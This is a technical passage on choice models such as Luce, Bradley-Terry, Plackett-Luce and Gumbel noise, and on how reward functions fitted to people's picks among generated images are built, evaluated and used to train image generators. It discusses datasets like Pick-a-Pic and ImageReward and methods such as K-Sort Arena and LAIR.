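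The accounts make different predictions when the stakes change. Suppose a user will print the chosen picture as a poster, which doubles the importance of every difference between the images. Someone whose choice probabilities match their beliefs would still pick A over B 62% of the time, since the beliefs haven't changed. Under rational inattention with the same λ, the log odds double and A wins 73% of the time. Random utility with a fixed amount of noise predicts the same increase, so this experiment could count against matching without showing that anyone is Bayesian. Sanborn and colleagues report that motivated participants can choose more consistently than matching implies, which is some evidence against matching.

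Another test would be to tell users which generator made the images. If people discount whatever the generator produces often, they should pick A less often once they learn that it is typical of that generator. Rational inattention predicts no change in the odds between A and B, as long as the candidates are still interchangeable to users before they look and information is as hard to get as before.

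## What the reward function measures

Fitting the K-way rule to people's picks gives a number for every image, whether or not those people are Bayesian. This number has two common readings. On the utility reading, it is how much a user values the image, apart from random noise. On the density reading, it is the logarithm of the user's preference distribution p*(x). Both readings give the same pick probabilities but lead to different advice about which images a generator should produce.

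### A free zero point and a free scale

Let γ be the choice sharpness, the factor that multiplies the reward in the exponent. The K-way rule is then

P(x | S) = e^(γ r(x)) / (sum of e^(γ r(y)) over all y in S).

The running example uses γ = 1. Doubling the rewards to 2, 1, 0 and −2 and halving γ to 0.5 would leave every product γ r(x) unchanged, so users would pick each image exactly as often. Doubling the rewards alone would change the picks. If A beats B 62.2% of the time, the user may care a little about the difference and choose consistently, or care a lot and choose erratically. Because the picks depend only on the product, setting γ to 1 is a convention, like the choice of zero point.

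People's picks determine the ratios between differences in reward. The gap between B and D is three times the gap between A and B on any scale. Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if one rise is three times another in Celsius, the same is true in Fahrenheit.

This makes it hard to compare people. If one user's log odds of choosing A over B are 0.5 and another's are 1, the second user may prefer A more strongly or may choose more consistently. If the second user's log odds are twice as large for every pair, we can't tell which explanation is right, however many more picks we collect.

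A quantity outside the images, such as price, can fix the scale. Suppose a service charges for images, and a user chooses A and B equally often when B is 10 cents cheaper. The gap between A and B is then worth 10 cents to that user. The sharpness of the user's choices doesn't affect this figure, because it multiplies a difference that is zero when the odds are even.

### Comparing rewards across prompts

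Suppose the four images in the running example show castles, and a second prompt, for horses, produces images with rewards 4, 3.5, 3 and 2. These are the castle rewards plus 3, and the added constant cancels in the K-way rule just as it does for pairs. Users therefore pick the best horse 47.4% of the time, the same rate as for the best castle. Their picks don't show that the worst horse has a higher reward than the best castle, or that the generator is better at horses. A fitted reward function still gives each image a number, but the constant for each prompt may depend on accidents of training, such as the starting values of the parameters.

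*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a related problem in scoring language models' answers. Bradley-Terry scores show which answer people prefer, but it is hard to set a threshold above which an answer is good enough. The proposed solution is to label some of the training answers good, normal or bad, and tie each label to part of a fixed rating scale. The labels improved average accuracy on three benchmarks by at most one percentage point, but those benchmarks mainly test ranking, which doesn't require an absolute scale.

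A "none of these" button could also help identify the constant. If rejecting the whole set always has a reward of 0, users reject the castles 14.8% of the time and the horses 0.9% of the time, and we can calculate the constant of 3 from those rates. This assumes that rejection is worth the same for every prompt, but someone with a difficult prompt may expect little from another attempt and settle for a mediocre image.

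### From Gumbel noise to the K-way rule

The utility reading is the random utility model. Write U(x) = r(x) + ε(x) for the utility of image x, where ε(x) is the noise. Assume that the noise is independent from image to image and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, for which

P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)),

where exp(z) is another way to write e^z. The standard deviation is 1.28, which is large when the rewards of A and D are only 2 apart. Write V for the sum of the choice weights in the candidate set. The K-way rule then follows in four steps.

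1. For any image y, U(y) is at most u if the noise is at most u − r(y). This has probability exp(−e^(r(y) − u)), which equals exp(−v(y) e^(−u)).
2. Differentiating gives the density of U(x) at u, which is v(x) e^(−u) exp(−v(x) e^(−u)).
3. The user picks x at utility u if U(x) = u and every other image is below u. Because the noises are independent, we can multiply the density for x by the probabilities for the others. The exponents add up, and the product is v(x) e^(−u) exp(−V e^(−u)).
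4. To cover every possible u, integrate this product. Substituting t = e^(−u) turns it into the integral of v(x) e^(−Vt) from t = 0 to infinity, which is v(x) / V.

The substitution in step 4 turns the choice into a race between exponential finishing times, the same race that produces Plackett-Luce rankings. Each image finishes at the random time e^(−U(x)), so the image with the highest utility finishes first. The rate of each image's exponential distribution is its choice weight, so the probability that A finishes first is A's share of the combined rate, 2.718 / 5.735 = 0.474.

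The clocks don't have to run at a steady pace. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) connects the Plackett-Luce model to the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians use for survival times. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. In the Cox model, hazard rates can change over time, but the ratio between any two stays constant. If all four clocks speed up and slow down together, each ringing order is as likely as before. We therefore can't tell from people's picks whether their impressions have Gumbel noise, because stretching or squeezing the utility scale would change the shape of the noise without changing any pick.

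The ratios do not stay constant if an image divides opinion. Suppose a user finds one image wonderful half the time and awful the other half, while three other images are always middling and equally good. The divisive image wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so a Bradley-Terry analyst gives all four the same reward and expects the user to pick it from the full set a quarter of the time, but the user picks it half the time. Nagpal argues on theoretical grounds that models of this family will probably misestimate preferences about polarising content. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* estimates a whole distribution of ratings for each answer, which can have two peaks.

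### When the noise has to be Gumbel

Luce asked in 1959 which noise distributions would produce his rule, and Holman and Marley found that the Gumbel distribution does. Yellott proved that it is the only one, up to a shift and a change of scale, if the model allows exactly the same choice probabilities as Luce's axiom for three options, both in pairs and all together. His proof assumes that the noise is independent and identically distributed across options, and that the difference between two noise terms can take any value.

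Choices between pairs of images aren't enough to identify the noise distribution, because several kinds of noise have differences that follow the logistic curve. One is the Gumbel distribution flipped left to right, which is why the best-first and worst-first ranking models give the same probabilities for pairs. Another is a distribution that Laha constructed in 1964. With three images, the pick depends on two differences at once, which rules out the alternatives to Gumbel noise. Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would identify every other noise distribution in the same way, but later found a counterexample. It doesn't affect the result for Gumbel noise.

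The theorem compares whole models, so a good fit to one set of images doesn't prove that the noise is Gumbel. For example, if all K images are equally good, any independent noise with a common distribution gives each a probability of 1/K.

Independence is also a restriction. Yellott notes that adding the same random amount to every option's utility never changes the choice, so that amount can have any distribution. If a user is in a good mood and likes all four castles more by the same amount, their picks will stay the same.

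Gumbel noise can arise naturally from taking a maximum because, as Yellott mentions, the Gumbel distribution is one of only three possible limits for the largest of many independent random numbers. A user who judges an image by its most appealing detail might have roughly Gumbel noise. One who judges it by its worst flaw would have noise closer to a mirror-image Gumbel distribution, and one who adds up many small impressions would have noise closer to Thurstone's normal curve. It isn't obvious which of these best describes people looking at generated images.

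### What a larger candidate set is worth

Gumbel noise also gives a simple formula for the value of having a choice. The highest utility in the candidate set is at most u only if every image's utility is. Multiplying the probabilities from step 1 gives

P(highest utility ≤ u) = exp(−V e^(−u)).

This is a Gumbel distribution again, shifted up by ln V. The standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of 0.577. If we subtract this from the noise so that it averages zero, which doesn't affect the picks, the expected utility of the best image is

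ln V = ln(sum of e^r(y) over all y in S).

Economists call this the log-sum. For K equally good images with reward r, it is r + ln K, so four such images are worth ln 4 = 1.386 more than one. Each doubling of the set adds 0.693. A draft grid of 24 equally good images would be worth 1.792 more than a grid of four, almost as much as the difference between A and D.

In the running example, the log-sum is ln 5.735 = 1.747, while the average reward of an image picked at random is 0.125. Adding D to the other three images raises the log-sum by only 0.066. Adding an image can never lower the log-sum, because there is always some chance that the user will like the new image best.

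The formula inherits the K-way rule's problem with near-duplicates. It counts three indistinguishable images of a blue castle as three separate chances to please the user, although the images share nearly all their noise and together are worth hardly more than one.

### Taste or error

Whether the user really gets 1.747 depends on what the noise represents. If it is momentary taste, someone in the mood for a stormy sky today enjoys D more than its reward implies, and the noise is part of what they get. The same applies if the noise represents lasting differences between users that the analyst can't see. If the noise is error, such as overlooking a sixth finger or clicking the wrong button, the user picks as if D were better but gets only its reward of −1.

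If the noise is error, the value of the pick is the average reward of the picked images:

0.474 × 1 + 0.287 × 0.5 + 0.174 × 0 + 0.064 × (−1) = 0.554.

| What the user gets | Value if noise is taste | Value if noise is error |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four at random | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| A, with no choice | 1 | 1 |
| A pick from A, B and C | 1.680 | 0.660 |
| A pick from all four | 1.747 | 0.554 |

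Letting users pick from all four images is better than giving them A if the noise in their choices comes from taste, but worse if it comes from error. With error, adding D to the set does harm because some users pick it by mistake. For four equally good images, the gain from having a choice is 1.386 if the noise is all taste, zero if it is all error, and in between if it is a mixture.

The difference matters less when people pick higher-reward images more consistently. With the same rewards and γ = 2, the log-sum becomes (1/γ) ln(sum of e^(γ r(y))), or 1.210, while the average reward of the picks rises to 0.766. Both approach 1, the reward of A, as γ grows.

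Asking users how satisfied they are with their pick would make it hard to tell taste from error. In step 3 of the derivation, the factor that depends on u is the same for every image, so the utility that users perceive in their pick has the same distribution whichever image they choose. Users who pick A and users who pick D both perceive an average utility of 1.747, but the average noise in that utility is 0.747 for A and 2.747 for D. Equal satisfaction across picks would support the Gumbel model without showing whether the satisfaction is justified. A better test might be to point out each image's flaws and see whether users want to change their pick, although this could also change their taste.

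### Reward as the log of a preference density

On the density reading, fitting a reward to people's choices means estimating a probability distribution. Dumoulin and colleagues state this as a theorem about pairs. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model with p*(x) as the choice weight, and that every pair of possible outputs has some chance of appearing in the data. The analyst fits a Bradley-Terry reward by minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's. This divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The theorem says that the best possible fit has

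e^r(x) proportional to p*(x), or r(x) = ln p*(x) + constant.

Setting r(x) = ln p*(x) makes the divergence zero for every pair, so no fit can do better. Any other fit that does equally well must also match every pair's log odds, so it can differ from ln p* only by a constant.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward function flexible enough to represent ln p*, and training that finds the best fit. People also see only the images that the generator produces. If it never draws a castle from above, their comparisons provide no information about the density for such images.

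As a check, Dumoulin and colleagues invented a p* over the numbers from −10 to 10, with a narrow peak at −2.5 and a wider one at 2.5. They drew 32,768 pairs of numbers at random, used the assumed formula to simulate a choice from each pair, and trained a small neural network on the results. After they exponentiated and normalised the network's rewards, the resulting curve closely matched p*. This shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, as they did here because the choices were simulated from the formula. Each option was also a single number, and Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that practical uses have far less data relative to the size of the problem.

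The scale problem also leaves it uncertain how concentrated p* is. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) assume that a person's utility is the log of a density they hold in mind, plus noise. They point out that recovering the density exactly requires knowing the type and level of the noise. Suppose the only possible images are A, B, C and D. The picks in the running example then imply that p* gives A a probability of 0.474 and D 0.064 if γ = 1, but 0.363 and 0.134 if γ = 2.

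The images that people pick are not a sample from p* either. If users compare random pairs from the four, A makes up 37.2% of the winners and D 9.5%, a flatter distribution than p* with γ = 1. Mikkola and colleagues derive a correction factor, which varies from point to point, that converts the winners' distribution back to the density. They tested their method on simulated choosers with a known noise level, using 1,000 comparisons for each dimension (each number needed to describe an option). Compared with an earlier method, it cut one measure of error by more than half when options had two dimensions, but only from 5.50 to 5.00 when they had 16, and an image has many thousands.

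A density fixes the constant for each prompt, because the probabilities must sum to 1, but it doesn't measure image quality across prompts. Suppose one prompt has ten possible images and another has a thousand, and the user loves all of them equally. Each image has a probability of 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, so the log densities differ by 4.6 even though the images are equally good.

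### Match the distribution or maximise the reward

If p* describes the images a person wants, a natural goal is a generator that reproduces p*. Dumoulin and colleagues show that the analyst can use the log of the generator's own probability as the reward, with no separate reward function. Since those probabilities sum to 1, the best fit is p*. In the running example, the generator would produce A 47.4% of the time and D 6.4%.

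If the reward measures utility, there is no reason to produce D when the generator can produce A. Always producing A gives an average reward of 1, compared with 0.554 for a generator that matches p*. This holds even if the noise reflects real taste, because the noise averages zero when a user gets only one image and has nothing to choose from.

If reward is read as utility, variety adds value when the user can choose and the noise reflects taste. The mixed set of A, B, C and D is worth 1.747, compared with 1 for four copies of A that share all their noise. Four different images that are all as good as A, with independent noise, would be worth 2.386. This supports producing different images, but not including bad ones when good alternatives exist.

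The penalised training goal behind direct preference optimisation can lead to either outcome. If people choose according to p*, the trained model has

π(x) proportional to π₀(x) × p*(x)^(1/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the penalty for moving away from it. If the starting model produces A, B, C and D equally often, β = 1 gives exactly p*, while β = 0.1 gives A 99.3% of the time. But if the starting model already matches p*, training with β = 1 squares the probabilities and raises A's share from 47.4% to 65.7%. An analyst who wants to match p* therefore has to take account of what the generator did before training.

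Even on the density reading, p* may not be a good target, as Dumoulin and colleagues note. One of their examples shows that people don't necessarily prefer what has high density. They trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and simulated a person who chooses between sentences in proportion to the model's probabilities. This person preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time. Every additional token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so a short sentence can have a high probability even if the model rarely generates short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues consider this behaviour unrealistic and suggest adjusting for length.

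Images from one generator usually have the same size, but differences in detail could have an effect similar to differences in size. The leaves on a tree can be arranged in very many ways, so each arrangement has a tiny share of the probability. A plain blue wall has far fewer versions, and a person who chose images by their probability density might prefer it for that reason alone.

### Densities depend on coordinates

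A density is an amount of probability per unit of something, so its value depends on the units. Suppose pictures differ only in brightness b, which ranges from 0 to 1, and a user likes every brightness equally. Exponentiating the constant reward and normalising over b gives a uniform p*, under which half the pictures have a brightness below 0.5.

Another analyst records the same pictures by c = b². The reward is still constant, so normalising over c gives a distribution that is uniform in c. A brightness below 0.5 means that c is below 0.25, so only a quarter of the pictures are that dark. Both analysts applied the theorem correctly to the same choices, but the first analyst's generator would make twice as many dark pictures as the second's. An analyst who only wanted to maximise the reward would avoid this problem, because a picture's reward doesn't depend on how anyone records it.

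The problem also arises in the other direction, when p* is uniform in b. If the user compares pictures with brightness 0.25 and 0.75, their densities over b are equal, which implies even odds. The density over c is the density over b divided by 2b, so the darker picture's density is three times as high, which implies that it wins 75% of the time. The user sees the same two pictures in both cases, so at most one of these predictions can be right. Mikkola and colleagues change coordinates in their method to spread the sampled options evenly, and they have to adjust the densities to compensate.

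Digital images avoid part of this difficulty. There are finitely many possible files, so p* can give each one an ordinary probability, which renumbering the files doesn't change. But the distribution still depends on how many files look nearly the same to people. If a million barely distinguishable files show a cloudy sky and ten show a clear sky, and all have equal rewards, cloudy skies get 100,000 times as much total probability.

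One solution is to divide p* by a reference distribution g, so that the choice weight is p*(x) / g(x), as in the Bayesian derivation with a background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Penalised training uses the starting generator π₀ as g. For β = 1, the target is π₀(x) × e^(r(x)), normalised, and both analysts would get the same generator. The result then depends on the starting generator. If it draws three blue castles for every red one and the user likes both equally, the trained generator will also draw them in that ratio.

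## Reward functions estimated from people's choices of images

Researchers train a neural network to take a prompt and an image and return a reward that fits the choices people made, so that it can also estimate rewards for images nobody has judged. Most of these networks start from CLIP or a similar model, which turns texts and images into lists of numbers so that a caption and a matching picture get similar lists. Later work followed the pattern of three datasets from 2023 and still uses the reward functions trained on them as a standard of comparison.

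### The datasets of 2023

The Human Preference Score is the closest of the three to the K-way Luce rule. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, trained it on picks that 2,659 Discord users made without instructions on how to choose. The users chose from four images in about 94% of the picks and from two or three in the rest. The images in a set differed only in the generator's random starting point.

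Wu and colleagues describe the training in words: it raises the similarity between the prompt and the picked image and lowers it for the others. They don't write out the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. The standard loss for such data is the negative logarithm of the K-way rule:

loss = −ln(e^r(pick) / (sum of e^r(y) over all y in S)).

In the running example, the loss is 0.75 if the user picks A and 2.75 if the user picks D. Minimizing the average loss is the same as maximum likelihood for the K-way rule.

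Wu and colleagues do use the K-way formula explicitly when they select images for retraining a generator. They keep the top-scoring of n images only if its predicted probability of being picked is above 2/n. With four images the threshold is 0.5, so A, at 0.474, would narrowly miss it. To find bad examples, they apply the same formula to the negative scores, and D would qualify at 0.579. This assumes that people follow Luce's rule both when they pick the best image and when they discard the worst, which is impossible for three or more images unless all are equally good, though the method may still work well enough as a rough filter.

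Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators through a data-labelling company. An annotator saw 4 to 9 images for a prompt, rated them on their match with the prompt, their fidelity and their harmlessness, and then ranked them. A written guide explained how to trade these criteria off when they conflicted, and inspectors sent invalid annotations back for relabelling. The rankings therefore partly reflect the guide. They cover 8,878 prompts and yield 136,892 pairs, or about 15 per prompt. For each pair in which x ranks above y, the loss is

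loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))).

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability.

The third dataset is Pick-a-Pic. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected its choices between two images, with ties allowed, through a web app. The version used for training has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. Let q(x) and q(y) be the Bradley-Terry probabilities that x and y win. If the user prefers x, the loss is −ln q(x). For a tie, it is

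loss = −½ ln q(x) − ½ ln q(y) − ln 2,

which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The last term is a constant, so a tie has the same effect on training as half a win for each image. Kirstain and colleagues also give less weight to each example from a prompt with many examples, so that a few busy prompts don't dominate. They call the resulting reward function PickScore.

After each choice, the app replaced the rejected image and left the winner on the screen. This complicates the analysis if the noise in a user's choices reflects lasting taste rather than varying from one choice to the next. Suppose all images have the same reward. An image that has won once is the user's favourite of two, so it has a 2/3 chance of also being the favourite of three and beating the new image, whereas the loss above uses a probability of 1/2.

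Before settling on this design, Kirstain and colleagues tried four images and two images, both without ties. Two images with ties led to the most engagement and the best agreement between raters. But raw agreement is bound to be lower with four images, so a lower figure doesn't mean that the picks are worse data. Two people who follow the rewards in the running example would pick the same image from all four 34% of the time, compared with 63% on average for the six possible pairs.

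### Predicting choices the network hasn't seen

Researchers test a reward function by training it on some of the choices and setting the rest aside. They then count how often people chose the image with the highest reward in the choices set aside.

| Choices | Chance | Reward function | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord picks, mostly from four images | 26.1% | 43.5% | 42.0% |
| Pick-a-Pic, two images or a tie | 56.8% | 70.5% | 68.0% |
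| ImageReward rankings, as pairs | 50% | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| DALL·E against Stable Diffusion, as pairs | 50% | 61.5% | 63.5% |

In the last column, the Discord and Pick-a-Pic rows show how often other people correctly predicted the original user's choice, and the other two rows show how often two people agreed. The bottom row comes from a separate study by Wu and colleagues, which used 398 pairs of images, one from each generator.

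Pick-a-Pic's percentages look high because of how Kirstain and colleagues score ties. A prediction earns half a point if exactly one of the prediction and the user's answer is a tie. Always predicting a tie would score 56.8%, the figure for chance, if 68 of the 500 test examples were ties. That may be why a general predictor of aesthetic quality also scored exactly 56.8%.

PickScore was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than people, and Kirstain and colleagues call its accuracy superhuman. With 500 test examples, the standard error of each percentage is about 2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. The people were the researchers' friends and colleagues and, as Kirstain and colleagues stress, didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

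A reward function can also outperform people at this task for a statistical reason, even if it has no information they lack. Suppose two people choose between A and B, both with the rewards in the running example. Someone who knows the rewards would always predict that the first person chooses A, and would be right 62.2% of the time. The second person's own choice matches the first person's only 53.0% of the time, because both choices are noisy.

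Agreement between people limits how accurate any reward function can be. If the more popular image in a pair wins with probability p, two independent people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The annotators for ImageReward agreed on 65.3% of pairs. If all the pairs were equally hard, p would be 0.777, and the best possible predictor would be right 77.7% of the time. If each pair were either unanimous or a coin toss, the limit would be 65.3%. The actual limit is somewhere between these, so ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% could be anywhere from 0.2 to 12.6 points below it.

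Even that comparison may favor ImageReward, because Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. The highest possible accuracy is lower when people pick from four images. If every Discord set were like the running example, the true rewards would predict only 47.4% of picks, so 43.5% would be close to the maximum.

### Newer comparisons

*Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several reward functions on Pick-a-Pic and on data from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Merchants there describe a garment, get a group of generated product images, and select the ones they like. The Alibaba data has 607,328 samples in groups of five. The measure is the chance that a picked image gets a higher reward than a rejected one from the same group, which for pairs is the accuracy.

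| Reward function | Pick-a-Pic | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H, without preference training | 63.0% | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| Human Preference Score | 65.9% | 50.3% |
| Human Preference Score, version 2 | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| PickScore | 74.2% | 58.2% |
| Lin and colleagues' PerFusionRM | 76.4% | 95.6% |

PerFusionRM starts from PickScore and adds information about the user, such as the style and price level of their shop. Lin and colleagues argue that Alibaba's generator already satisfies general preferences, so users choose by personal taste. That may partly explain the results, but CLIP-H, which measures how well an image matches its text, did best among the general functions on the Alibaba data, so matching the text evidently still mattered. Fashion photographs are also unlike most Pick-a-Pic images, and every version of PerFusionRM in the ablation study (a comparison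 with parts of the system removed) used some information about the user. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of knowing the user from that of training on Alibaba's data.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits personal reward functions to the choices of 631 Pick-a-Pic users and holds back 50 pairs from each user for testing.

In at least one recent comparison, the older reward functions matched human ratings about as well as general-purpose AI models did. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, asked more than 40 AI researchers to rate pairs of images from 14 open generators. PickScore had a correlation of 0.50 with the human ratings, compared with 0.46 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.41 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.40 for both ImageReward and version 2 of the Human Preference Score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so newer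 models may do better.

### Why accuracy doesn't test the K-way rule

Accuracy on pairs depends only on which of the two rewards is higher. Doubling all four rewards in the running example would leave a network's accuracy unchanged, but would raise A's predicted chance of being chosen over B from 62% to 73%.

PerFusionRM is an extreme case. Lin and colleagues' formula puts the cosine similarity between text and image, which lies between −1 and 1, directly into the exponent. If the formula is taken literally, the model can never give one of five images more than a 65% chance of being picked. It can still rank picked images above rejected ones 95.6% of the time, because ranking doesn't depend on how far apart their scores are.

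To test the network's calibration, a researcher could collect the held-out pairs in which it gives one image a 73% chance of being chosen, and count how often people chose that image. With 400 such pairs, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a true rate of 62% would be easy to distinguish from 73%. The count can include pairs from different prompts, since the test doesn't require anyone to judge the same two images twice.

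A reward function can be perfectly calibrated on pairs even if the K-way rule is false. People who discard the worst image first, or who compare the images one after another, can fit the Bradley-Terry model in every pair and still break the rule for larger sets. To test the rule, a researcher would have to fit the rewards to pairs and then, without refitting, predict which image people pick from sets of three or four.

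The Discord data allow a rough version of this test, with 530 picks from two images, 953 from three and 23,722 from four. If one reward function and a fixed amount of noise explain all of them, the choice sharpness should be the same for each set size. It might be lower for sets of four if people find them harder to take in. If the rewards are known and the pairs resemble those in the running example, the 530 picks would give an estimate of the sharpness for pairs with a standard error of about 0.09, which is enough to detect a fall from 1 to 0.7 but not a small change. However, users decided how many images to request, so a difference between set sizes could also be a difference between users. Assigning set sizes at random would avoid this problem.

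### K-Sort Arena

K-Sort Arena (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a website that ranks image and video generators by having people compare several outputs at once. It shows voters four images by default, each from a different anonymous generator. Voters can pick the best or rank all four, with ties allowed.

Ranking four images sounds like a job for the Plackett-Luce model, but Li and colleagues use normal distributions, as Thurstone did. Each generator i has an ability θ_i, and the quality that voters see in one of its images is θ_i plus normal noise with standard deviation β_i. The probability that generator 1 beats generator 2 is

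Φ((θ_1 − θ_2) / √(β_1² + β_2²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The site doesn't treat the abilities as known. It keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each generator and revises both after every vote by Bayes' rule. For a ranking of four, it adds up the revisions from all six pairs as if they were independent, which overstates how much the site has learned.

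Li and colleagues say that K-Sort Arena reaches a stable ranking 16.3 times faster than Elo, the chess rating system that earlier sites of this kind used. Their evidence is a simulation of 50 generators with a preset order. Elo needed 11,692 comparisons to recover the order exactly, and K-Sort Arena needed 716. But each K-Sort Arena comparison ranks four generators, which make six pairs. Counted in pairs, K-Sort Arena used 4,296 comparisons, which makes it 2.7 times faster than Elo.

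Most of the speed-up comes from tracking uncertainty and choosing opponents more carefully. Showing four images instead of two only about doubled the speed when the rest of the method stayed the same, and showing six added little. Li and colleagues say that they favour generators of similar strength and pairs that have rarely been compared, but their printed formula selects the opponents with the largest difference in score, presumably because of a misprint.

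The simulated voters were also unusually reliable. In one test they always followed the preset order, and in another they departed from it 5% of the time, however close the two generators were. Under the Bradley-Terry model or Thurstone's, voters prefer the worse generator much more often when the two are close. Under Bradley-Terry, a generator whose reward is higher by 0.1 wins only 52.5% of the time, and ordering the pair correctly with 95% probability takes roughly 1,100 direct comparisons. Ranking 50 generators would therefore probably take many more real votes than simulated ones.

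Li and colleagues had collected just over 1,000 real votes by August 2024. The voters were professors and graduate students in visual generation, who had training and a guide that weighted aesthetics and the match with the prompt equally. Li and colleagues built a leaderboard from these votes, but the votes don't test the efficiency claim. They also count a single pick from four images as three pairwise comparisons, although it is equivalent to only 1.5 when the images are equally good.

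### Training generators on whole groups

Direct preference optimisation needs the probability that a model produces a given output. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, and their probability of producing a particular image is too hard to calculate. The usual substitute is to add noise to the image and measure how much better the trained model removes it than the starting model does. This improvement is used as an approximation of the reward, so a loss that matches the choice model exactly in theory matches it only approximately in training.

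Lin and colleagues use this substitute to train Alibaba's generator on groups. Since merchants can keep several images, they start from the Plackett-Luce model and ask how likely it is that every kept image ranks above every rejected one. For each kept image x, they calculate

v(x) / (v(x) + sum of v(y) over the rejected images y),

and then add the results, citing an assumption of independence. If a user keeps A and B from the running example, the terms are 0.665 for A and 0.547 for B. Their sum is 1.212, which can't be a probability. The loss that Lin and colleagues actually minimise adds the logarithms instead, which amounts to multiplying the terms and gives 0.364. The correct Plackett-Luce probability is 0.450.

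If the user keeps only one image, the formula is the K-way rule and the problem doesn't arise. With two or more, the loss treats each kept image as if the user had chosen it from a set that excluded the other kept images. PerFusionRM's training target instead divides the probability equally among the kept images, so A and B would each get one half.

The two treatments misestimate the gap between rewards in opposite directions. Suppose users rank the four images by the Plackett-Luce model and always keep their top two, and the true gap between A and B is 0.5. With unlimited data, the generator's loss would estimate the gap at about 0.68, and PerFusionRM's at 0.24. The overestimate would make the generator favour A more strongly than users do.

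It isn't clear how much the group loss helps in practice. In their ablation study, Lin and colleagues replaced it with ordinary training that ignores rejected images, not with a loss for pairs. The full system beat direct preference optimisation on pairs by 26.44 to 25.03 on the Alibaba data, but it also had information about the user, and PerFusionRM itself produced the scores. In commercial use, generated items got 13% to 18% more clicks than human-designed items from the same shop, and their conversion rate was 17% higher. This comparison with human designs doesn't test the choice model.

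Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, take a different approach with a method called Diffusion LAIR. They collect all the Pick-a-Pic images for a prompt into one group and score them with PickScore, ignoring the users' own choices. For a group of N images, each image gets the weight

w(x) = e^(r(x)/τ) / (sum of e^(r(y)/τ) over the group) − 1/N.

The first term is the K-way rule with choice sharpness 1/τ. An image has a positive weight if its predicted pick probability is above average. Let s(x) be the improvement in removing noise from image x. The loss is

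−(sum of w(x) s(x)) + (λ/N) × (sum of s(x)²),

where λ is a positive number that limits how far the model moves. The best value of s(x) is N w(x) / (2λ), which is always finite. By contrast, a loss for pairs keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, so a pair with a single recorded choice never gives the training a reason to stop.

LAIR uses the K-way formula without assuming that s(x) behaves like a reward. In the running example, with τ = 1 and λ = 1, the targets for A, B, C and D are 0.448, 0.075, −0.151 and −0.372. The gap between the targets for A and B is larger than the gap between those for C and D, although the rewards for A and B differ by only half as much as those for C and D. The targets follow pick probabilities, whereas direct preference optimisation with a Plackett-Luce loss would make them follow the rewards. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier method, Diffusion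 LPO, that uses such a loss on ranked lists.

The groups that LAIR uses aren't candidate sets that people chose from, because the web app showed its users two images at a time. Any bias in PickScore also passes into the training.

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the information in the scores LAIR needs. On one set of prompts, the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average PickScore of 21.24 before training and 21.99 after it. When LAIR used only the identity of the highest-scoring image in each group, the average reached 21.94, which preserved over 90% of the gain. With the full order but equal spacing between ranks, it reached only 21.73. Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying the highest-scoring image, which is similar to the information a person gives by picking one image from a group.

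LAIR also improved the scores from ImageReward and the Human Preference Score, which it hadn't used in training. It raised the generator's score from 42.4 to 51.4 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects. The main comparisons use automatic scores rather than human judges. Since the reward functions were trained on similar images and similar kinds of choices, they may share some mistakes.

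### What people respond to in an image

A reward function scores an image with a single number, which doesn't show why people chose the image. To find the reasons, Parthasarathy and colleagues asked raters to compare each pair of images overall and on aesthetics, artifacts (visible glitches), anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects. Every attribute except the presence of the requested objects correlated strongly with the overall rating.

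People may still care about getting the objects they asked for. If both generators usually draw them, that attribute rarely explains why one image wins. The same person also gave all seven ratings for a pair, so someone who liked an image overall may have rated its style and composition more generously. Measuring how much each attribute matters would require pairs that differ in only one attribute.

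The raters were AI researchers, and a check against college students found fairly similar ratings, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. Instructions could make a bigger difference. K-Sort Arena's instructions to voters give the prompt half the weight, whereas the Discord users could ignore their own prompt if they liked the result. Reward functions trained on users' own choices seem to favour attractive images. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a more attractive image than CLIP-H did, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well, and Wu and colleagues report a similar shift for the Human Preference Score.

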